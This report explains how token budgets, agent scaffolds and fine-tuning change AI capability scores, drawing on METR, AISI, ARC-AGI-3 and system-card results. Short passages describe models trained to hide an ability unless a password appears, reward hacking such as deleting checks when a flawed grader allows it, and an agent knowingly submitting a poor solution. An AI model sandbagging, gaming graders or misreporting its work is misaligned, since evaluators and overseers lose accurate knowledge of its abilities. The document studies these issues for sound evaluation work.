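A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing 70 tasks five times each would cost around $3,500, which a small organisation can afford. Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If a $10 attempt works a quarter of the time, each success costs $40. Cost per success is high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again with a huge one because the model keeps running after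 a fatal mistake. It is lowest somewhere in between, though an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability may have to spend more.

The token budget can also change an evaluation's main result. In later work, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in this length across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

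A small token budget hurts performance most on long tasks because they need more tokens. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed is proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling a task's length multiplies the minimum by between 1.6 and 2. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions, and a week's work billions. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

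The effect is much less consistent outside cyber. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
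| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual limits are already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench scores barely changed with a budget more than 600 times as large, perhaps because a model that lacks the medical knowledge can't make up for it by using more tokens.

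Scores also depend on how the evaluator divides the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

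Letting a model submit again within a run improved scores on all five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. The higher figure overstates the gain for users with real questions, who usually have no answer key. Even the lower figure counts a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. Feedback is a fairer part of the test for code, because users can often run a check themselves.

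An outsider can match these settings if the evaluator publishes them. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of scores against tokens instead of a single number. If the outsider's own curve is still rising when her money runs out, she knows her score is too low, though not by how much. McFadyen and colleagues produced their curves with one scaffold that they deliberately kept simple, and they treat the results as a lower bound because a scaffold built for a particular test can raise the same model's score further.

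## Agent scaffolds

A scaffold takes more work to write than a prompt but needs no extra access to the model, and several good scaffolds are free.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a scaffold by what it controls: the text that the model sees, how the model's actions take effect, and when the run ends. If s is the current state of the task, each turn looks like this:

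c = C(s),  a ~ π(a | c),  s′ = U(s, a)

An agent's scaffold is everything except its model, π. The procedure C picks the text c to show the model, and the model replies with an action a. The procedure U carries out the action and updates the state, and the procedure T determines whether to stop.

### One question in two scaffolds

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. A question in this style might come with a spreadsheet of a library's purchases and ask how much the library spent on books by authors born in Norway, with the answer in whole dollars, using only digits.

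The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, starts by sending the model the question, instructions and a description of each tool. The model writes that it needs the list of authors and asks to run a short script that opens the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the script, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between calls. The model looks up the authors one by one, and when a search returns an error, it tries another spelling. After a dozen turns it has found three Norwegian authors, adds up the prices and submits "$412". The sum is right, but the scorer rejects the answer because of the dollar sign.

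Starace tested a scaffold that gives the model three roles with different instructions. The planner reads the question and writes a short list of steps: open the file, list the authors, look up where they were born, add the prices. Its instructions forbid it to use tools or answer the question. The actor uses the tools to follow the list, with instructions to build on earlier findings and not to repeat actions that failed. Suppose it submits "$412". The rater checks whether the answer addresses the question in the right format and rejects it, citing the dollar sign. The planner revises the list, the actor submits "412", and the rater accepts, which ends the run. The rater has no answer key, so it might have accepted a wrong total if the actor had missed a book.

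METR's Triframe scaffold checks actions instead of answers. Before each step, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose what to do next, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal. In Starace's simpler third design, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out in a new conversation that starts with the plan.

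### Where the skill goes

A scaffold's designer has to choose the tools. mini-SWE-agent, a free scaffold advertised as a 100-line agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and OpenCode, an open-source alternative, add tools for searching and editing files. The model has to read the description of every tool on every turn. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured these descriptions together with the standing instructions at about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Extra tools don't always help. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard software repairs changed by at most one task.

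The conversation grows with every turn, and a model can read only so much text at once. Claude Code and OpenCode handle this with compaction, which replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary. mini-SWE-agent stops when the text no longer fits. This ended 11 of its 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, while the other two scaffolds lost at most one run each. Compaction might not have made many of those 11 runs succeed, since the other scaffolds failed most of the same tasks.

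Scaffolds also differ in how they handle errors. If a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode ends the run. On 445 easier repairs with the same Qwen model, OpenCode ended 34 runs this way, and 33 of them failed. It scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the early endings causing the gap, but the increase was not statistically significant.

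Starace measured recovery more directly, as the share of runs that hit a tool error and still ended with the right answer. On GAIA's harder questions, the share was 38% for the simple loop, 57% for the planner, actor and rater, and 51% for the planner and executor. A rater may catch mistakes that go uncorrected in the simple loop, but Starace didn't test this.

Stopping rules can let an agent quit too early or run too long. In METR's tests, GPT-5 often ended its runs in OpenAI's Codex by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. METR adds messages that tell the model how much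 of its token budget remains.

The scaffold's designer also decides how much of the task to leave to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compares several levels. At the most automated level, the software handled every critical step and the models only filled in templates, so they all tied. At the barest level, the models did everything, including copying out the cleaned records, and their scores diverged, but a weak model may have failed at the copying rather than at the decision being tested. The paper concludes that nobody can interpret a score without knowing which level produced it.

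### How much scaffolds change scores

Starace ran five models in the three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. These are the results on the 86 harder questions.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 |
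| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. That held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all.

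The table behind the 28-point gap for Opus leaves out attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. This may explain much of the gap, because the two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and Opus's scores in them were within about a point of each other. Tools can't explain every difference between scaffolds, though, because Haiku's scores in the two structured ones differ by 26 points.

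METR tested whether using plain scaffolds makes it underestimate models. Its default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, aren't tuned for any particular company's models, while Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own. In February 2026 METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It compared the scaffolds using the bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and recalculates the time horizon each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

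METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed. METR also notes that people normally use the commercial products interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's tasks give the model no help. It tested GPT-5, not the version that OpenAI trained for Codex, which may do better in Codex.

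The difference was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000.

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work out the same rules again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used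 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast in the adapter.

OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The model scored 7.8% in the official test, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction.

Astra's score of 99.9% is the closer estimate of what the model can do, and the Standard harness left an elicitation gap of at least 37 points. The right score to compare with Sol's official 7.8% is 62.7%, because both come from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage put 99.9% next to 7.8% without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

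### Why the results differ

Some reported differences between scaffolds may be noise. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard repairs, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

With so few tasks, even a real difference is hard to detect. Two runs disagree on about six of the 45. If all six favoured the same scaffold, the probability of a split that lopsided by luck alone would be

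p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

which only just counts as significant. Liu and Han calculate that a 13-point difference on 45 tasks would show up about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test can detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published comparisons run a few dozen tasks once, so a lead of several points in one of them means little.

Noise doesn't explain all the differences between scaffolds. Starace's largest gaps are well outside the margin of error, and the 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 is too large to put down to luck. Liu and Han also found real effects from particular pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode lagged with the Qwen model, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard repairs, while the two were less than 2 points apart on the easier ones. METR's preliminary results also suggest that the best scaffold depends on the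 model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A scaffold tuned for one model may therefore be the wrong one to copy for another.

The time limit also affects how much scaffolds appear to differ. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in five scaffolds on 50 circuit-design tasks. Scores ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours, but only from 80% to 86% after six hours, a difference of three tasks. Some scaffolds had mainly made the model faster, which an evaluator with a tight time limit would have mistaken for greater ability.

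The most useful distinction may be whether a scaffold leaves out something the model needs. ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness does, because it discards reasoning that the model could have used on its next move. METR, like Liu and Han, compared working scaffolds on mostly software tasks, where a command line is enough for nearly everything. Once a scaffold supplies what the task requires, further refinement seems to add little, at least for software work. Dan and colleagues found similar results when they ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a scaffold called Pi on 642 repairs. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. However, every combination of model and scaffold solved at least 84% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

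An evaluator can't tell from a single score whether her scaffold is missing something. Starace suggests running at least one other scaffold on the same benchmark, which takes few resources and would expose the worst cases.

### What copying a scaffold costs

Labour is the main expense. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did less tuning for the rest. That is roughly 80 to 120 hours, which a small team can manage if it has someone with the right experience.

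Work on the scaffold can improve a model's score. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Elicitation covers more than the scaffold, so the scaffold may not account for the full 29-point difference. Still, an outsider who tested the model in a poor set-up would have seen about half the score it could reach.

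Better models have since made much of that effort unnecessary for software repair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% on the same benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Someone who waited for the newer model would have passed 62.2% with this free scaffold and no tuning. The survey also finds that complicated scaffolds don't reliably beat simple ones, and that companies' own scaffolds score 2 to 4 points higher than the best open ones with Claude and Gemini models of the same generation.

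On the 45 hard repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 in mini-SWE-agent, 38 in OpenCode, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code, depending on the run. Each attempt cost about 40 cents, so running all 45 cost around $18. Running the 445 easier repairs would cost about $180 even at the same price per attempt. Checking whether a copied scaffold works as well as the original is therefore cheap if the task set already exists.

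*Position* (2026), which argues against treating coding scores as properties of models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard differ by 20 points or more between scaffolds. The leaderboard entries come from different teams, so the difference may reflect how well each team set up its scaffold as much as the scaffold's design.

People copying an evaluation most often go wrong when they set up the scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2026) in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their test computers before Pi and OpenCode would install. Even then, 13 runs failed because the scaffolds and the scoring software used different versions of a program. METR had to rescore some correct answers that its software had rejected for containing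 spaces or line breaks. Published code doesn't prevent these problems, much as the drawings for the TEA laser didn't show which tolerances mattered. They are easier to track down than faults in a laser, though, because a failed run leaves a transcript.

Copying an old version of a scaffold may be good enough. Liu and Han found that, with Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code came within one task of the current one on the hard repairs. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled. A company may therefore gain little by keeping its latest coding scaffold secret.

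The ARC-AGI-3 result shows a different kind of know-how, which is easy to copy but also easy to miss. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results by ruling out scaffolds made specially for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. Retained reasoning and compaction are such settings, so anyone who knows they matter can switch them on. Learning that they matter took longer. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's low scores puzzled it at first. ARC Prize went back and forth with the company many times about how to test its models.

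Strands Agents says its open-source scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.95%, compared with an official 30.16%. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, other developers can reach similar scores with public software.

A scaffold is harder to replace when the model has trained on it. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Anyone who obtains such a model without its scaffold may badly underestimate what it can do.

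### Scaffolds written by AI models

The labour of building a scaffold will matter less if models can do it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a strong model (the builder) write scaffolds for a weaker one (the target) without changing the target's weights. They used four benchmarks, with 3,900 questions in total, on theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know, believe and want).

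The builder works inside a coding scaffold such as Codex or Claude Code. It starts with a rules file, sample code for calling the target, and 195 questions with answers, a random 5% sample for validation. It writes a scaffold, runs the target on the validation questions, records the score, studies the wrong answers and revises the scaffold. Each validation run counts against the builder, and the median builder used five. When it has finished, it hands over a program, and a person runs it on the full benchmark, which the builder has never seen.

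GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 across the four benchmarks without a scaffold. The best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex, raised this to 0.91. Across all 57 scaffolds for this target the average was 0.76, and every one of them beat the unaided model. A scaffold that people had designed for theory of mind reached 0.94. The share of that human-made improvement that an automatic scaffold recovered is

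(score with automatic scaffold − score without) / (score with human scaffold − score without)

which comes to 94% for the best run and 61% for the average one.

The quality of the model writing the scaffold mattered more than the number of attempts. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88, while those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself averaged 0.68. Opus 4.7's scaffolds improved from 0.71 to 0.86 as it used more reasoning to write them. Extra validation runs made almost no difference. Scores on the sample averaged only about 2 points higher than on the full benchmark, so the sample was a good guide to it.

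Most of the improvement came from moving work from the target to ordinary code. One of the benchmarks, BigToM, asks questions that depend on whether a character noticed a change. The story often makes this clear, so a program can find the relevant sentence and choose the matching answer. In the scaffolds that recorded this, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of BigToM's questions. Nearly every scaffold also made sure that answers were in the right format and used a separate procedure for each benchmark.

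This gain is useful to someone who wants the tasks done, but it is harder to interpret as a measurement of GPT-5.4-mini. In one scaffold that Opus 4.7 wrote, code or fixed rules answered every question and scored 0.88, so the score reflects Opus 4.7's programming ability and almost nothing about GPT-5.4-mini.

Gains this large seem unlikely to carry over to long agent tasks. The four benchmarks consist of short questions with a fixed set of answers, and many of the questions follow a pattern. Software repairs differ much more from one another, and a program that solves one won't solve the next. The scaffolds already did worse where patterns no longer held. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, the eight strongest scaffolds averaged almost 100% at the simplest level and 70% when the beliefs were nested four deep.

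A builder would also get less feedback. It can run 195 short questions quickly, and each has a single right answer, but five percent of Terminal-Bench 4.0 is three tasks. Liu and Han's figures suggest that even 45 long tasks would be too few to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. The builder would need a much larger practice set, and each round of revision could take hours.

Evaluators also care most about the strongest models, which have less to gain from scaffolds. With Gemini-3.5-flash as the target, scaffolds raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.87. Most of that gain came from BigToM, and the scaffolds lowered Gemini's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Qian and colleagues found the largest improvements where the target had the most errors to correct. They recommend applying scaffolds selectively when the model is already strong, and testing them on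 a wider range of benchmarks.

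## Fine-tuning recipes

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting or scaffolding, changes a model's weights. The recipe for repeating someone else's fine-tuning consists of the training data, a way to grade answers, the training procedure and enough computing power to run it. Davidson and colleagues listed fine-tuning on task-specific data alongside prompting and scaffolds as a common way to improve a finished model. Ordinary users are less able to copy fine-tuning than the other two methods.

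### What a recipe contains

The invented institute that tested software repairs skipped fine-tuning. Suppose it later gets a model that it can train. It could begin by recording engineers as they fix faulty programs. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to do what the engineers did. If c is the text in front of the model at some step and a is what the engineer did next, training raises the sum

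Σ log π(a | c)

over all the recorded steps. The model learns by imitation, so the institute has to pay skilled people to make good recordings.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded solutions. The model tries each repair many times, a grader gives every attempt a reward, and training raises the average reward by making the choices in the better attempts more likely. The grader matters most, because mistakes in it train the wrong behaviour. If deleting a check counts as passing it, the model will learn to delete checks. A hidden check can grade a software repair, but no simple program can recognise good advice about a failed laboratory experiment, so experts have to write a marking scheme or rate answers by hand.

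The procedure covers the remaining choices, such as the mix of tasks, how much each training step can change the weights, and when to stop. A model that trains too long on a few hundred tasks may memorise them, so the institute would keep some tasks out of training and stop when scores on those no longer rise. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the model has to produce many attempts at every task.

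### Why a recipe is harder to copy than a prompt

Anyone who has a prompt can test it by pasting it in, but testing a fine-tuning recipe requires a model that can be trained. Outsiders can train open-weight models themselves, but for closed models they depend on whatever training service the developer sells. When METR experimented with OpenAI's models in 2024, the service offered only supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR thought full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results.

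Data costs money even when the method is public. In the same experiment, METR trained a model to judge which action an agent should take next, using 8,947 human ratings of actions. If each rating took one minute, that is about 150 hours of work for one modest component. The raters needed to understand the tasks.

Developers can buy some of this data. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's time horizons are based partly on a task set whose descriptions are public, and argues that a developer could raise its score by generating similar tasks or hiring data companies to write them. This is one person's opinion, but the problem is real, since a model trained on near-copies of the test tasks may improve much less on other work of the same length.

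Outsiders rarely see the failed runs. A finished recipe gives the mix of data that worked, but leaves out the mixes that made the model worse, the grader that the model learned to exploit and the run that went on too long. Someone who has only the final version doesn't know which details matter. Trial and error also takes more resources here than with prompts, because each failed run uses compute as well as time.

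A fine-tuning recipe produces a set of weights, and anyone who has those weights has the improvement without needing to know the recipe. A developer that wants to protect the recipe must therefore protect the fine-tuned model too.

AI agents may also take over some of the labour. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page tracks a public test in which an agent must improve a small model with a fixed amount of compute and no starter code or human help. The agent chooses the data, the training method and how to use the compute. The final score averages results over four models and seven benchmarks, so a trick that works on only one model or benchmark won't help much. However, small models are cheap to experiment on, so an agent that does well on this test may still struggle when a single failed run is expensive.

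### What OpenAI's training added to GPT-4

A newly trained language model mostly continues text. Developers use post-training, which is large-scale fine-tuning, to make it follow instructions and use tools. METR's experiment, published in March 2024, is an early attempt to measure how much post-training adds. It compared the gain from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with the gain from METR's own work on the finished model.

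METR had rare access to GPT-4 before post-training. It ran this version and two released ones, from March and June 2023, in the same basic scaffold. It then kept the June model and improved the scaffold with clearer prompts, more tools, and the trained judge, which picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% (±2) |
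| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | All tools and the trained judge | 38% (±6) |

By METR's count, OpenAI's post-training added 26 points. That was about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation shows why. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the margin of error on their difference would be

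√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points

or slightly more than the gain itself. (Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the errors aren't really independent.)

The test had 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a misconfigured computer and answering hard science questions. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had stopped rising by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results. METR had used none of the tasks while developing its agents.

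The developer's know-how made the larger difference, but outsiders didn't need to rediscover it. A customer who used GPT-4 in June 2023 benefited from OpenAI's post-training without learning anything about the recipe. Outsiders start from a model that already contains the most expensive work, which helps explain why headline capability levels are much easier to reproduce than methods.

METR also concluded, more tentatively, that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The experiment is too small to be strong evidence for this. METR tried one set of techniques on one family of models, and fine-tuned only the judge, not the model that chose the actions. It also picked tasks that suited agents of that strength, and question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight. Dangerous abilities might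 leave more room for improvement, because developers have spent less effort on them.

The 26 points could also be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more work might have raised its 5%. Palisade Research's results on InterCode-CTF at the end of the same year suggest that prompting and extra attempts could still add far more than 8 points on some tests.

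### Finding an ability that a model hides

METR couldn't tell how close it had come to the limit of what GPT-4 could do, because nobody knew that limit. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Performance with the password set a known limit, so the study could check how much of the ability each elicitation method recovered without the password.

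One study used two kinds of model trained to hide an ability, one with a standard method and the other with a newer method meant to hide it more robustly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models trained with the newer method.

The type of task may explain part of the difference. A prompt has to change only one decision to change a multiple-choice answer, but writing a program takes many decisions, and one bad line can break it. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it.

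Fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting. A prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model already shows in response to some text. Training rewards the behaviour directly and changes the weights to produce it, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess which words would bring it out. When a prompted model scores low, the evaluator doesn't know whether the ability is missing or the prompt is poor. If a serious attempt at fine-tuning also fails, a missing ability becomes the more likely explanation.

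Fine-tuning may teach a model an ability instead of revealing one it already has. If a model improves greatly after a few dozen examples, it could probably do most of the task already. After tens of thousands of examples, the score reflects the data as much as the original model. This matters more to an evaluator who wants to know what a customer can do with the released model than to one who wants an upper bound on what someone with the weights could achieve, since they can teach the model too.

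Models with planted secrets are also limited as evidence, because their designers knew which ability to look for and had a good way to score it. A real evaluator may lack both, and a fine-tuning run with the wrong data or a weak grader can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

### OpenAI's test of its open-weight model

Fine-tuning is hard to ignore in safety tests of open-weight models, since anyone can train them after release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out what a capable and hostile group could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

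OpenAI's researchers imagined a group with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group could train an existing model much further, but couldn't build one like it from scratch. The researchers played this group themselves, using the reinforcement learning software the company uses for its own reasoning models.

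They trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for cybersecurity on 264 hacking exercises. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Training improved many biology scores, partly because the model used the browser better and partly because it answered questions that the released model declines. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and trailed it on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had collected extra data for that task. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as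 well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues reviewed the failed attempts and found that few were due to weak hacking skills. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, and gave up too early on approaches that were working. General training had already covered these skills, and a few hundred specialised exercises didn't improve them much.

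The researchers also published some of their failures, which is unusual. They tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, choosing among several proposed actions, and making repeated attempts. None of these methods added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Outsiders can avoid repeating a few failed approaches, although an approach that failed in 2025 might work with a better model.

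Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, though it ran some of the tests with SecureBio. The researchers trained only gpt-oss and left the rival open models as they were, so they probably overstated its lead over what people could already build.

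Other gaps suggest the evaluation underestimated the model. The researchers called their training data small and incomplete, and their scaffolds were basic. Even with its resources, OpenAI couldn't be sure it had reached the model's limit.

| Part of the study | Available to an outsider? |
|---|---|
| The model before the extra training | Yes, as a free download (the study used a near-final version) |
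| Some training data and tests | Yes, from public sources |
| OpenAI's internal data and unpublished tests | No |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning software | No, but public alternatives exist |
| Details of the training runs | No, only a general description |
| The trained models | No |

An outside group could therefore test the main claim, that extra training leaves gpt-oss at or below o3's level, by trying to train gpt-oss past that level. The group would need a lot of money and its own specialists, and its failure would mean little if it were less skilled than OpenAI's team. It couldn't repeat the study itself, because Wallace and colleagues withheld the details and the trained models to avoid helping the kind of attackers they had imagined.

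The results describe models from mid-2025, when OpenAI considered all released models well below its High level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High. The share of a model's ability that comes from further training may also have changed, and nobody has published a comparable study of a model as strong as Astra.

### Fine-tuning in developers' safety tests

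Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting its tests and safeguards. The card may cover a helpful-only version, which the developer has not trained to decline harmful requests. It may also cover a task-specific version, which has had extra training on the dangerous ability being tested, as gpt-oss did. Helpful-only versions are common in 2026 system cards, but task-specific ones are hard to find.

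*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, and found limited evidence that it did so. One commenter, who had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled that everyone agreed then that fine-tuning would come eventually. He was surprised that it still wasn't the norm almost three years later.

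OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists scaffolding and prompting as the methods the company used to draw out Astra's abilities. OpenAI calls the resulting scores a lower bound and warns that further prompting or fine-tuning could raise them. It also reports helpful-only results for its hardest biology tests. The new tests require predictions about unpublished experiments, and OpenAI set a provisional warning threshold for each.

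| Test | Released Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The two versions score about the same, so refusals weren't holding Astra back on these tests. Neither comes near a threshold. A task-specific test would show whether a version trained for such predictions would come closer.

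Refusals matter far more on OpenAI's easier biology tests. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between these two scores, and testing a helpful-only version would have narrowed the range. The uncertainty had little effect on the decision, since OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology anyway.

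Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also came out in September 2026. Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training. It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores on known biological weapons, where refusals would have lowered the results, and noted that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. For automated tests on novel weapons, it used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's description of these versions doesn't mention one trained specifically for the tests. In July, Anthropic had also used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the ability needed.

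One reason to skip task-specific training is that it often wouldn't change the outcome. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards. It says it may skip laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't push the frontier, if the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The same reasoning could apply to fine-tuning, but not to thresholds that a developer says its model hasn't crossed, as Anthropic says of Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons. A stronger test could change the outcome there.

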